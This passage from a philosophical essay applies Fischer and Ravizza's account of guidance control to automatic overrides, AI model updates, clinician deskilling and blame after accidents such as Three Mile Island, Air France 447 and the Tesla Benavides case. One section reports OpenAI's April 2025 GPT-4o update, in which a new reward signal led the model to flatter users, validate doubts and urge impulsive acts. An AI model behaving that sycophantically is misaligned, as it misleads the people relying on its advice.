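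Frankfurt objected that John's inability isn't what excuses him. Suppose there are no sharks, but an irresistible desire to do something else would have overwhelmed John if he had begun to consider a rescue. He still couldn't have saved the child, yet he seems responsible for failing to, because the desire never arose and he walked on for his own reasons.

In a 1997 paper that became the basis for part of the 1998 book's chapter on omissions, Fischer concludes that responsibility for an omission requires guidance control, not the ability to do otherwise. He treats the mechanism behind an omission as the one that leads to what the person does instead. In John's case, that is whatever led him to walk on, and it responds to reasons in both versions of the story. The versions differ in the outer path. If John had jumped in, the sharks would still have stopped the rescue, but without the sharks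 or the irresistible desire, he would have saved the child. So he has guidance control over his failure only in Frankfurt's version.

Most machine overrides resemble the sharks because they affect what happens after someone acts, not what she can consider. Suppose the barriers at a level crossing come down in front of and behind a car. The driver could escape by breaking through the barrier, but she doesn't want to scratch the paint, so she gets out and the train hits the car. If she had tried to break through, her braking system might have detected the barrier and stopped the car. If she had time to try, her responsibility depends on both what the system would have done and what she believed.

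| Would the system have stopped the car? | What did she believe? | Responsible for failing to clear the track? | Responsible for not trying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | She could get through | No | Yes |
| Yes | The system would stop her | No | Probably not |
| No | She could get through | Yes | Yes |
| No | The system would stop her | She had control, but her mistake may excuse her | Her mistake may excuse her |

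If she had tried and the system had stopped the car, she would not be responsible for leaving it on the track. The override would then be part of the actual sequence, and we would have to examine how the manufacturer decided to make it react to barriers.

### The same device in two cases

Swenson doubts that Fischer and Ravizza can reach these verdicts. On their account of consequences, we leave out triggering events that didn't happen, such as Carla's missile launch. In one of their cases, the sharks are penned, and an evil observer would have released them if John had jumped in. Fischer and Ravizza count the release as a triggering event, leave it out, and hold John responsible. But in the original case, where the sharks are free, a shark's sensing that John is in the water seems to be a triggering event too, and if we left that out, he would also be responsible there. They reply that the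 shark's sensing him wouldn't *initiate* anything, because it would result from his jump. Swenson answers that the observer's noticing him would also result from his jump.

The objection is serious for overrides, because the same braking system can appear in both kinds of case. If we count its reaction as a triggering event, we leave it out. The driver who brakes for the child then gets credit for stopping, as she should, but the driver at the crossing is responsible for failing to clear the track, even if the system would have stopped her. If we don't count its reaction as a triggering event, the driver at the crossing is excused, but the driver who brakes for the child loses her credit, because the system would have stopped the car whatever she did.

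Swenson discusses Byrd's proposal to leave out only the choices of rational agents. A braking system isn't a rational agent, so the driver who stops for the child would still lose her credit, though she would keep it if a human instructor had been ready to brake instead. It is hard to see why her credit should depend on whether the standby was a person or a computer.

Randolph Clarke proposes a different condition, which applies only to omissions. A person is responsible for not doing something only if she would have been able to do it had she intended to. The driver at the crossing fails this condition if the system would have stopped her, and the condition doesn't apply to the driver who brakes, so it gives the right verdict in both cases. Swenson's main objection is that someone who votes for one candidate and thereby refrains from voting for another should be responsible for both or neither.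 Similarly, the driver who brakes for the child also refrains from running the child over. On Clarke's condition, she is responsible for braking but not for refraining, since the system would have prevented her from hitting the child.

That result is odd, but it matters more for the theory than for accident investigations, because investigators rarely have to decide who deserves credit for avoiding a collision. Clarke's condition seems the better guide for an operator whom a machine would have blocked, but it can be hard to apply. For example, cars often let a driver cancel automatic braking by pressing hard on the accelerator. If the driver at the crossing didn't know this and would have pressed gently, we have to decide whether she was able to drive through.

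### When the override acts

If the driver doesn't notice the child and the system stops the car, stopping wasn't something she did. She may still be responsible for not braking, though only the system prevented an injury. An override can also cause harm. In another of the stories about Hank, the software overrides him and his car kills someone it would otherwise not have hit. His own reasoning didn't lead to the death, so on the narrow view he lacks guidance control over it unless he had some earlier reason to distrust the software.

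The F-16 shows how far the narrow and wide views can differ. When the automatic override saves an unconscious pilot, nobody in the cockpit is reasoning, so a defender of the narrow view has to look to the people who designed and approved the override. But *Meaningful human control* (2021) applies tracking and tracing to a whole "human-AI system". That system could satisfy both conditions while the pilot is unconscious, if the plane climbs because the pilot would want to live and its designers have the understanding that tracing requires.

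*Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, by Chris Ovenden, concerns an override that someone chooses because she wants it to act for her. Akrasia is weakness of will. We can picture the chip as an implant that does nothing while its owner acts on her judgement, but makes her follow that judgement when she is about to give in to temptation. Suppose a habitual shoplifter has one fitted. She sees a watch and judges that she shouldn't take it. When she starts to reach for it anyway, the chip makes her walk away.

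If her mechanism includes the chip, it is better than moderately responsive to reasons, because it makes her act on every sufficient reason she recognises. Fischer and Ravizza require less than that. She has also taken responsibility for the mechanism, since she knows how it works and accepts praise and blame for what it makes her do. Yet it seems wrong to say that she guided herself out of the shop. Ovenden argues that someone can act intentionally from a suitably responsive process that she has taken responsibility for and still not guide her action, so Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions are not sufficient for guidance control. This objection is more fundamental than Todd and Tognazzini's, in which the character Tony was supposed to have guidance control without being responsible.

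Fischer and Ravizza could reply that the chip is a different kind of mechanism from her practical reasoning, as Black's device was. That difference explains why her reasoning didn't produce the action, but she has taken responsibility for the chip's kind of mechanism too, so she still seems to meet the conditions. They could also question Ovenden's assumption that having guidance control means actually guiding the action. If "guidance control" is only a name for whatever control responsibility requires, perhaps she has it, because she had the chip fitted for this purpose.

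She does deserve some credit for having the chip fitted. But we would give her a different sort of credit if she had resisted the temptation herself, and we can't explain that difference if the mechanism always includes the chip. The same is true of a driver who buys a car for its emergency braking. The driver and the system together pass Fischer and Ravizza's test both on the day she brakes for a child and on the day the system brakes for her. To distinguish the two days, a defender of the wide boundary needs a further condition about which part of the mechanism produced the action, whereas the narrow view already distinguishes them.

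### What the four views imply

The narrow view gives the simplest answer for a driver who brakes in time and has never relied on the system. The override is not part of her mechanism, though her beliefs about it may be.

On the wide view, the answer depends on the theory behind it. By Clark and Chalmers's conditions, the override is not part of this driver's mind, because she doesn't consult it or trust it to do anything for her. On Hutchins's approach, the driver and the car could be one system for avoiding collisions, and the override would be part of that system even when it does nothing, just as a pilot who cross-checks the speed bugs and finds no mistake is still part of the cockpit system. This reasonably describes how the car avoids collisions, but it does not make the override part of her decision to brake.

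Experiments on the parts would support this distinction. If a researcher disables the automatic braking system while the driver is attentive, she still stops for the child, but if he disables it while she is distracted, the car hits whatever is in front of it. The system is therefore a backup, like a second kidney. It is a good candidate for a component of the mechanism by which the car avoids people, but not of the process by which this driver moved her foot.

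If there is no single boundary, we can treat the driver's braking and the engineers' choice of when the system should brake as separate actions with separate mechanisms. The engineers' choice may deserve close examination even if the system never brakes. Drivers could switch the system off if its threshold makes the car brake for shadows, or stop watching the road if the threshold makes the system look infallible.

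### Evidence about reliance

To separate the effect of the device from the effect of believing in it, researchers could put drivers in a simulator and vary both.

| | System on | System off |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver told that it is on** | Ordinary use | Belief without the device |
| **Driver told that it is off** | Device without the belief | Neither |

If drivers brake later whenever they think the system is on, whether or not it is, their belief is causing the delay. If they brake later whenever the system is on, even when they think it is off, something else about the system must be affecting them, such as a change in how the pedals feel. The emergency braking would have to be set to act too late to interfere with the measurement.

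*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator study that measures drivers' behaviour and uses questionnaires about their experience of control. Participants overtake on a two-lane road in a car that controls its own speed and part of the steering. Both kinds of evidence are useful because a driver may feel fully in control while leaving most of the driving to the car, or feel that the car is interfering when it has done nothing.

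In a real case, an investigator would want to know what the driver had been told about the system, whether she thought she could cancel it, and whether it had ever braked for her before. The car's data might show when she lifted her foot off the accelerator, when any warning sounded and when the system braked. If she began to brake before the warning and had driven just as carefully in her old car, there would be little reason to include the override in her mechanism. If she had started reading messages at the wheel only after the system had twice saved her from a collision, her trust in it would help explain how she drove, even on a day when it did not act.

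## Is a retrained system still the same mechanism?

A driver trusts her car because it has twice braked for her. If the maker installs new software overnight, she will drive to work with beliefs she formed about the old version. On the narrow view, the update only makes her beliefs out of date. On the wide view, software she relies on can be part of the mechanism she acts from, so the mechanism may have changed too.

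Whether a mechanism stays the same matters to Fischer and Ravizza's theory because the test of responsiveness holds the mechanism fixed, and because a person's earlier acceptance of responsibility carries over only to mechanisms of the same kind.

The standard of sameness can be very strict when testing for responsiveness, since only the software running that afternoon matters for the crane accident. Ownership needs a looser standard. If every new version counted as a new kind of mechanism, the operator would have to take responsibility again after each update, however small. But if the kind is defined too broadly, she may take responsibility for it because of several good versions and then act from a bad one.

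### Three ways a system can change

The dermatologist's program could change in at least three ways. In scheduled retraining, the maker trains it on new images, tests it and releases a new version, perhaps twice a year. This changes its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In continual learning, the program adjusts its own parameters using the cases it processes while in use, so there may be no specific day when one version replaces another.

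The third kind of change alters the program's instructions or memory but not its parameters. The clinic might instruct the program to recommend removal whenever a case is uncertain, or the program might store notes on the dermatologist's past decisions and use them in later recommendations.

Even a single decision is harder to test when the system has a memory. If we held everything in its memory fixed, including what the dermatologist had just typed, it could never respond to a new reason. McKenna raises the same objection to holding a person's neurons fixed. So we have to keep the parameters and standing instructions the same and let the facts of the case vary.

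There are at least four criteria for deciding whether the changed program is still the same mechanism.

| Criterion | Scheduled retraining | Continual learning | New memory or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same parameters | Different | Different after every adjustment | Same |
| Same training process | Same if only the data are new | Same while the learning rule stays the same | Same |
| Same function | Same | Same | Same, unless the instructions set a new task |
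| Same pattern of response to reasons | Depends on which cases it now gets wrong | Probably the same from day to day, but perhaps not over a year | May differ at once, and only for some users |

Parameters are easy to compare but are a poor guide to whether a retrained system is still the same mechanism. Two versions could differ in every parameter and still give the same recommendation for every mole, while one new instruction could reverse half the recommendations without changing any parameters. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, compare the first possibility to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank.

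The training process is a better criterion for whether a retrained system is the same mechanism, because Fischer and Ravizza care about where a mechanism came from. If a saboteur slipped mislabelled images into the training data, he would resemble the scientists who implanted a violent desire in Judith. But the generality problem returns, because nearly every version comes from "training on labelled pictures of moles" and no two come from training on exactly the same pictures in the same order.

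Judging sameness by function fits how people usually talk, since the clinic would still call the new version its mole checker. But by that test, a version that missed every melanoma on dark skin would also be the same mechanism.

The pattern of response seems the best of the four criteria, because receptivity is a matter of which reasons a mechanism recognises, and a user learns from experience about the program's answers, not its parameters. But two patterns can be more or less alike, so somebody has to measure the difference and decide how large it must be for the mechanism to count as a different one.

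### The compatibility of an update

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced a way to compare an update with what users have already learned. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

compatibility = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model got right.

Suppose that out of 1,000 moles, the old program is right about 800 and the new one about 900, and that both are right about 700. The score is 700/800, or 0.875. The new program corrects all 200 of the old one's errors but makes 100 new ones, all in cases where users had good reason to trust the old program.

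Suppose also that the dermatologist had learned exactly where the old program failed. She accepted its recommendation in the 800 cases it got right and judged the other 200 herself, getting 180 of them right, for a total of 980. If nobody tells her about the update, she will divide the cases as before. She will accept 700 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones, and again get 180 right by herself. The total falls to 880, even though the updated program gets 100 more cases right than the old one.

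A different update could have had the same accuracy without this effect. If the new program had kept all 800 right answers and corrected 100 errors, its compatibility score would have been 1 and the total would have stayed at 980.

The example exaggerates the loss, because nobody knows a program's weaknesses this precisely. The update does the most damage to the user who observed the old version most closely, while a dermatologist who accepted every recommendation would have gone from 800 right answers to 900.

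Bansal and colleagues tested updates on three high-stakes classification tasks and found that standard machine-learning methods did not produce compatible updates. They proposed penalizing new errors when retraining a model, and report that this allows updates that are more compatible and still accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), a follow-up on improving the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy, explains that a heavier penalty will probably increase compatibility but reduce accuracy, because it forces the new model to predict more like the old one. A maker may therefore have to choose between a more accurate model and one that its users already understand.

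A single score can also hide large differences between users. Suppose two clinics each had 400 of the 800 cases that the old program got right, and all 100 new errors occur at the second. The score is 1 at the first clinic and 0.75 at the second. The program is as reliable as before for the first clinic's doctors, but those at the second can no longer rely on much of what they learned.

The kind of error matters as well. If the 100 new errors all concern moles under fingernails, the maker can warn users in one sentence. If the errors have nothing in common, the score is still 0.875, but no warning will help much.

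When a program keeps learning, it matters which earlier version it is compared with. Suppose the program changes every night, each time losing 1% of the original right answers it still had, without regaining any. Every morning it scores 0.99 against the previous day's version, but after 30 nights it scores only 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, against the version the dermatologist first learned to use. To find out whether her acceptance still applies, an investigator should compare the program with the last version she had a fair chance to get to know.

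### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) documents an update that changed how a system responded but not its name or purpose. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released a noticeably more sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a language model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

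OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the new version.

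Late that Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives along with the user's messages, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. So in less than a week, the same person could have used the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again.

If sameness depends on parameters, Sunday's new instructions left the mechanism unchanged, although OpenAI introduced them to change how the model behaved. If sameness depends on function, the mechanism stayed the same all week. The training process was the same under OpenAI's general description, fine-tuning on ideal responses followed by reinforcement learning, but different if the description includes the reward signals. Of the four methods, only comparing patterns of response could detect both the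 retraining and the new instructions.

In a hypothetical case, a woman who has used ChatGPT for a year asks it on the Saturday whether to resign from her job that night. The earlier version might have raised objections, but this one encourages her. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it, so she has little reason to suspect a change. If her mechanism includes the program, her year of experience is poor evidence about the version she is using, and it is doubtful that she has made that mechanism her own. On the narrow view, she has simply received bad advice from a source that has become less trustworthy.

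OpenAI also reports that a user's stored memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In such cases, two people using the same version would have received different patterns of response, and a test without their stored memories could have missed the difference.

### Where regulators draw the line

Regulators have to decide when a changed product needs a new review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without a new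 submission for each. The 2024 version of the guidance, which is not binding, lists retraining, data management, performance evaluation and update procedures among the methods to cover. A plan for the dermatologist's program might allow retraining on images from new cameras, provided each version still recognises a stated share of melanomas.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. A "substantial modification" is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Under Recital 128, a system changed in this way should count as new and undergo a new assessment. Changes from continual learning don't make a system new if the provider determined and assessed them beforehand.

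Both approaches settle in advance which changes will leave a system the same. This could work for ownership too, since an operator could accept a program together with a plan for how it may change. But the changes are hard to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that with deep learning, the method behind most current AI, there is no general guarantee that anyone can predict the effects of training on new data. They know of no technique for setting reliable limits on the change in behaviour, and doubt that researchers will develop one soon. A maker can still promise to test each new version and discard those that do badly. With continual learning, the maker would have to keep testing while people used the system, or hold back each adjustment until it passed.

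For general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring changes in behaviour. Testers could compare the two models' overall capabilities or their answers to individual questions. They could also estimate the change with less effort from the amount of computation or data used in fine-tuning. In the dermatologist's case, comparing overall accuracy would show only that her program had improved from 80% to 90%, while comparing individual answers would reveal the 100 new errors. Pacchiardi and colleagues think there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one, and they leave the threshold to policymakers.

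The legal line between the same product and a new one can differ from the line that matters for guidance control. A new operating system might affect compliance, and so make the program legally new, even if its user noticed no difference. Retraining that follows an approved plan leaves a product legally the same, even if the errors move to cases where the dermatologist used to trust it. The regulator examines the maker's plan in order to protect patients, and can approve it without the dermatologist ever hearing of it.

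### When the human changes

The program can also stay the same while the person using it changes. If the mechanism includes both, an unchanged version number doesn't show that the mechanism is the same. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to find polyps in late 2021. The AI was on some days and off others, so they could see how the same doctors performed without it. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

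In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, or 22.4%. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, and the mix of patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had previously achieved without it. The AI may have only partly made up for a loss of skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The review *Augmentation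 or erosion* found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss of skill.

A later trial in Norway found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI period and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they had many more months of practice by then. The results for experienced doctors are compatible with a drop of about five percentage points, so the trial doesn't rule out an effect nearly as large as the Polish one.

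The two studies may not conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors probably still knew how to recognise adenomas but may have been looking less carefully. This fits Budzyń and colleagues' assumption that constant support leaves people less motivated and less focused when they have to decide alone.

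The question of whether a less attentive doctor acts from a different mechanism resembles the one about Brown and his burst of energy. It seems more natural to say that her mechanism is the same but has become less receptive. People's attention and eyesight vary throughout their lives, and we don't normally say that they have to take responsibility for their judgement again each time these change.

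This gives a defender of the wide view a reason to allow gradual changes in software as well. But the doctor may not know about her own decline, because she gets no signal when she misses an adenoma. She may need somebody to show her how her detection rate has changed. If the clinic has the figures and keeps them from her, it may bear more responsibility for the next missed adenoma than she does.

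### Whether earlier acceptance still applies

Whether the dermatologist's earlier acceptance covers the updated program depends on what she accepted. If the maker told her that it would retrain the program twice a year and send her a list of new weaknesses, she accepted something broader than one version. But she could not reasonably accept whatever the maker might install, because Fischer and Ravizza require her to base her beliefs on appropriate evidence, and experience with one version is little evidence about every version that might follow.

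The investigator could then run both versions on the kinds of moles the clinician usually sees and look at the new errors. If there are few, or if the maker had warned her about that type of error, her acceptance probably still holds. Her records might show whether she read the warning, could have gone back to the old version, and began to examine those moles more closely.

An experiment could show whether she had adapted. The investigator would give her cases in which only the new version is wrong, mixed with cases in which both versions are right. If she catches most of the new errors, she has learned how the current program behaves. If she approves them but still checks the cases where only the old version was unreliable, she is still relying on what she learned about the old version. Her failure to adapt would be excusable if the maker had changed the program without telling her, but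 much less so if she had deleted three warnings unread.

Her acceptance might also hold for some decisions and not for others. Her experience is good evidence about the 700 cases that both versions get right, because the program still responds to them as it did when she learned to trust it, but it is misleading evidence about the 100 new errors, where the program responds differently. This gives us a reason to divide the program into two mechanisms, and the reason doesn't depend on whom we want to blame. Without it, the division would look like the trick that would rescue the theory from the example of Tony by giving him one mechanism for slapping you and another for slapping everybody else.

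## When the nearest operator takes the blame

It could take an investigator months to find out what the dermatologist knew about each version of her program. But after a highly publicised accident, people often decide who is to blame within days, and they tend to choose whoever was at the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) uses the title's term for operators who take the blame for accidents over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology, because the machine can still seem faultless if the operator was at fault.

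She writes mainly about public perceptions of blame in the United States, not legal liability, but she thinks these perceptions can enter official reports and the law.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe had accidentally stopped the water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The automation shut the reactor down and started backup pumps, as designed. But somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, so the backup water couldn't get through. A relief valve also jammed open and let cooling water drain out.

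Nothing in the control room showed that the valves were closed. The operators had no direct reading of the water level either, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the core melted.

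Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems and called for better control-room design, but it also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish agrees that the operators made things worse, but adds that managers had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters and told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

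### Air France 447

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic while flying from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot can't work without that measurement, so the plane switched to a mode in which the pilots had control and the computers no longer prevented a stall. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but one of Flight 447's pilots raised it.

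The plane's angle of attack should have been about 3 degrees, and the plane would stall at 10. The angle eventually reached 41, so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Lowering the nose was the right action, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Raising the nose silenced it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. Shortly before the crash, one of them said, "we don't understand anything". The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the pitot tubes froze.

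French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of causes, including the frozen tubes, the feedback from the plane's systems, and the crew's training and responses. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. CNN mentioned this only in the second half of its story.

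Elish thinks the rules for certifying autopilots encourage this kind of blame. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover itself causes an accident, no certified part has failed, so only the pilot can be called faulty.

### Does a narrow boundary cause the injustice?

Elish points out that if we focus only on the operators, we miss the control that designers, managers and regulators had. But drawing a narrow boundary around the operators doesn't by itself cause the injustice, and a wider one wouldn't necessarily prevent it. Even within a narrow boundary, we wouldn't condemn the operators at Three Mile Island if we judged them on the information they had.

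If an instrument had shown the operators that the water was low, they would presumably have left the pumps on. Their judgement therefore passes the test of reasons-responsiveness, and they can be excused because a misleading reading kept them from knowing the facts. If we also hold the instruments fixed, the operators fail the test and so lack guidance control, because a falling water level would not have changed what they did. Either way, we have no good reason to blame them for switching off the pumps.

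To blame the nearest operator, we would have to draw the boundary of the deciding mechanism narrowly and assume that the operator had good information. The crane operator would notice 95 people in 100 with a direct view of the yard, but only 30 with her screen. Anyone who says she should have noticed the man is judging her as if she had the direct view, when she had only the screen. Her judgement may be sound, but that doesn't show she could have used it to save him.

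People who judge an operator after an accident can also forget how little time the operator had. A reader of the transcript from Air France Flight 447 can spend an hour working out why the stall warning kept stopping and starting, but the pilots had about four minutes, with other alarms sounding.

Elish's own counterexample supports this explanation. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. If a technician quickly entered a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error as if it hadn't, so the technician would give another dose. The technicians were the operators closest to the accidents, yet newspapers blamed the computer. Elish gives two reasons. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.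 And the technicians had no way of knowing anything was wrong unless patients said they felt pain.

Flight 447 is less clear. Elish writes that when the stall warning first sounded, the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. On a narrow assessment, one could therefore fault their actions in the first minute but excuse much of what they did later, when lowering the nose brought the warning back. Even the early mistake is partly excusable, because the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbus planes and so had little practice flying without automation.

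A narrow boundary leads to injustice if an inquiry examines one operator and then stops, but this is only a reason to examine more people. The manager who ignored the filters at Three Mile Island, for example, made his own decision, and we can't assess it by examining the people in the control room.

### The test car in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Soon afterwards, the local police chief told a newspaper that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

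The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, issued a preliminary report in May. The software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic braking, but Uber's system disabled that braking while it was driving the car. Elish cites a news report that the Volvo's system would otherwise have been expected to stop the car in time.

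Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down just before the crash. When Elish wrote, it was still disputed whether she had been looking at the screen for monitoring the car or at her phone. In its final report in November 2019, the safety board concluded that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little to prevent complacency among them. Prosecutors had decided earlier that year not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

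The operators at Three Mile Island could not have learned the water level from their instruments, however long they watched them. The safety driver could have watched the road through the windscreen, and if she didn't see the pedestrian because she was watching her phone, she was responsible for not knowing the pedestrian was there. We can therefore find fault with her without assuming she had better information than she did.

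That doesn't justify the early confidence that Uber was blameless. People are bad at monitoring a machine that seldom requires intervention, and Google changed the direction of its self-driving project because it didn't think it could solve the problem of handing control back to a human. A driver whose attention drifts after hours of monitoring has a much better excuse than one who picks up a phone, and her employer is correspondingly more responsible for what happens. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) classes the Tempe driver as a moral crumple zone because the footage revealed gaps in her capacity to act as a backstop. This seems right about the job she was given, but it doesn't excuse her use of the phone.

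### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, turned on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

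In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. The jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which supports Tesla, the plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three features it lacked: a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The Chamber replies that such features were not standard in 2019 and that the third might have made cars brake for things that weren't there.

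Tesla (2025) argued after the verdict that McGee alone caused the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he had neither read nor followed the warnings. He also admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. These are good reasons to hold McGee responsible, but they don't show that Tesla wasn't also responsible. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom had refused to treat McGee's admission of unsafe driving as proof that he alone was to blame. Stempel (2025) reports that she gave particular weight to his statement that he had counted on Autopilot to prevent a crash. She also let the claim about inadequate warnings go to trial, partly because drivers might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in the manual on the car's touchscreen.

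In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, a central question about Tesla is whether the outer path was sensitive to its decisions. Suppose Tesla had made Autopilot unavailable on that road. If McGee would have reached for his phone anyway, the restriction would have made no difference. If he looked away only because he believed the car would stop, the restriction might have saved Benavides Leon's life. McGee's testimony is evidence for the second possibility, but he had an obvious interest in sharing the blame.

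Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In September, the plaintiffs responded that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the appeals court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

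The jury's percentages divide legal fault rather than measure guidance control. They have to add up to 100%, so a jury that assigns more to Tesla must assign less to McGee. Moral responsibility doesn't have to be divided this way, so McGee could be fully responsible for taking his eyes off the road and Tesla fully responsible for how it designed and described Autopilot.

The effect of the percentages also depends on who sues. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing, according to Marquette Law School. The finding that cost Tesla $242 million after a bystander died could therefore have cost it nothing if McGee had died instead.

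### How people divide blame in experiments

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. Elish's theory would predict this pattern, although participants judged short invented stories rather than real accidents.

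Later work suggests that telling people about the automation may not be enough. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a preliminary survey, asked fire-service personnel to assume that an ambulance drove itself and that nobody on board needed to operate it. They still chose the onboard crew most often as the party mainly responsible, and most gave the same answer under both driving conditions. But they could choose only one main party. Those who wrote that responsibility was broader or depended on circumstances chose a variety of parties, so the answers may exaggerate how far participants blamed the crew alone.

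*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) uses a more detailed design, in which mock jurors divide fault among a victim, the user of an AI system and the company that deployed it. They also answer separate questions about each party, such as whether it clearly contributed to the harm. Researchers could adapt this design to test whether people judge operators as if they had better information than they did. The researchers would keep the accident the same and vary only what the user could see.

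Drivers' sense of control is also poor evidence. In the simulator study described in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to notice and intervene. The researchers expected drivers who reacted faster to feel more in control, but drivers tended to report more control when they had reacted more slowly. This may be because a late reaction needs a larger correction, which the driver notices more. The result is preliminary, since there were only 24 participants, all from a student and research community. Still, if a driver says she felt in control, a court shouldn't infer that she could have prevented the crash.

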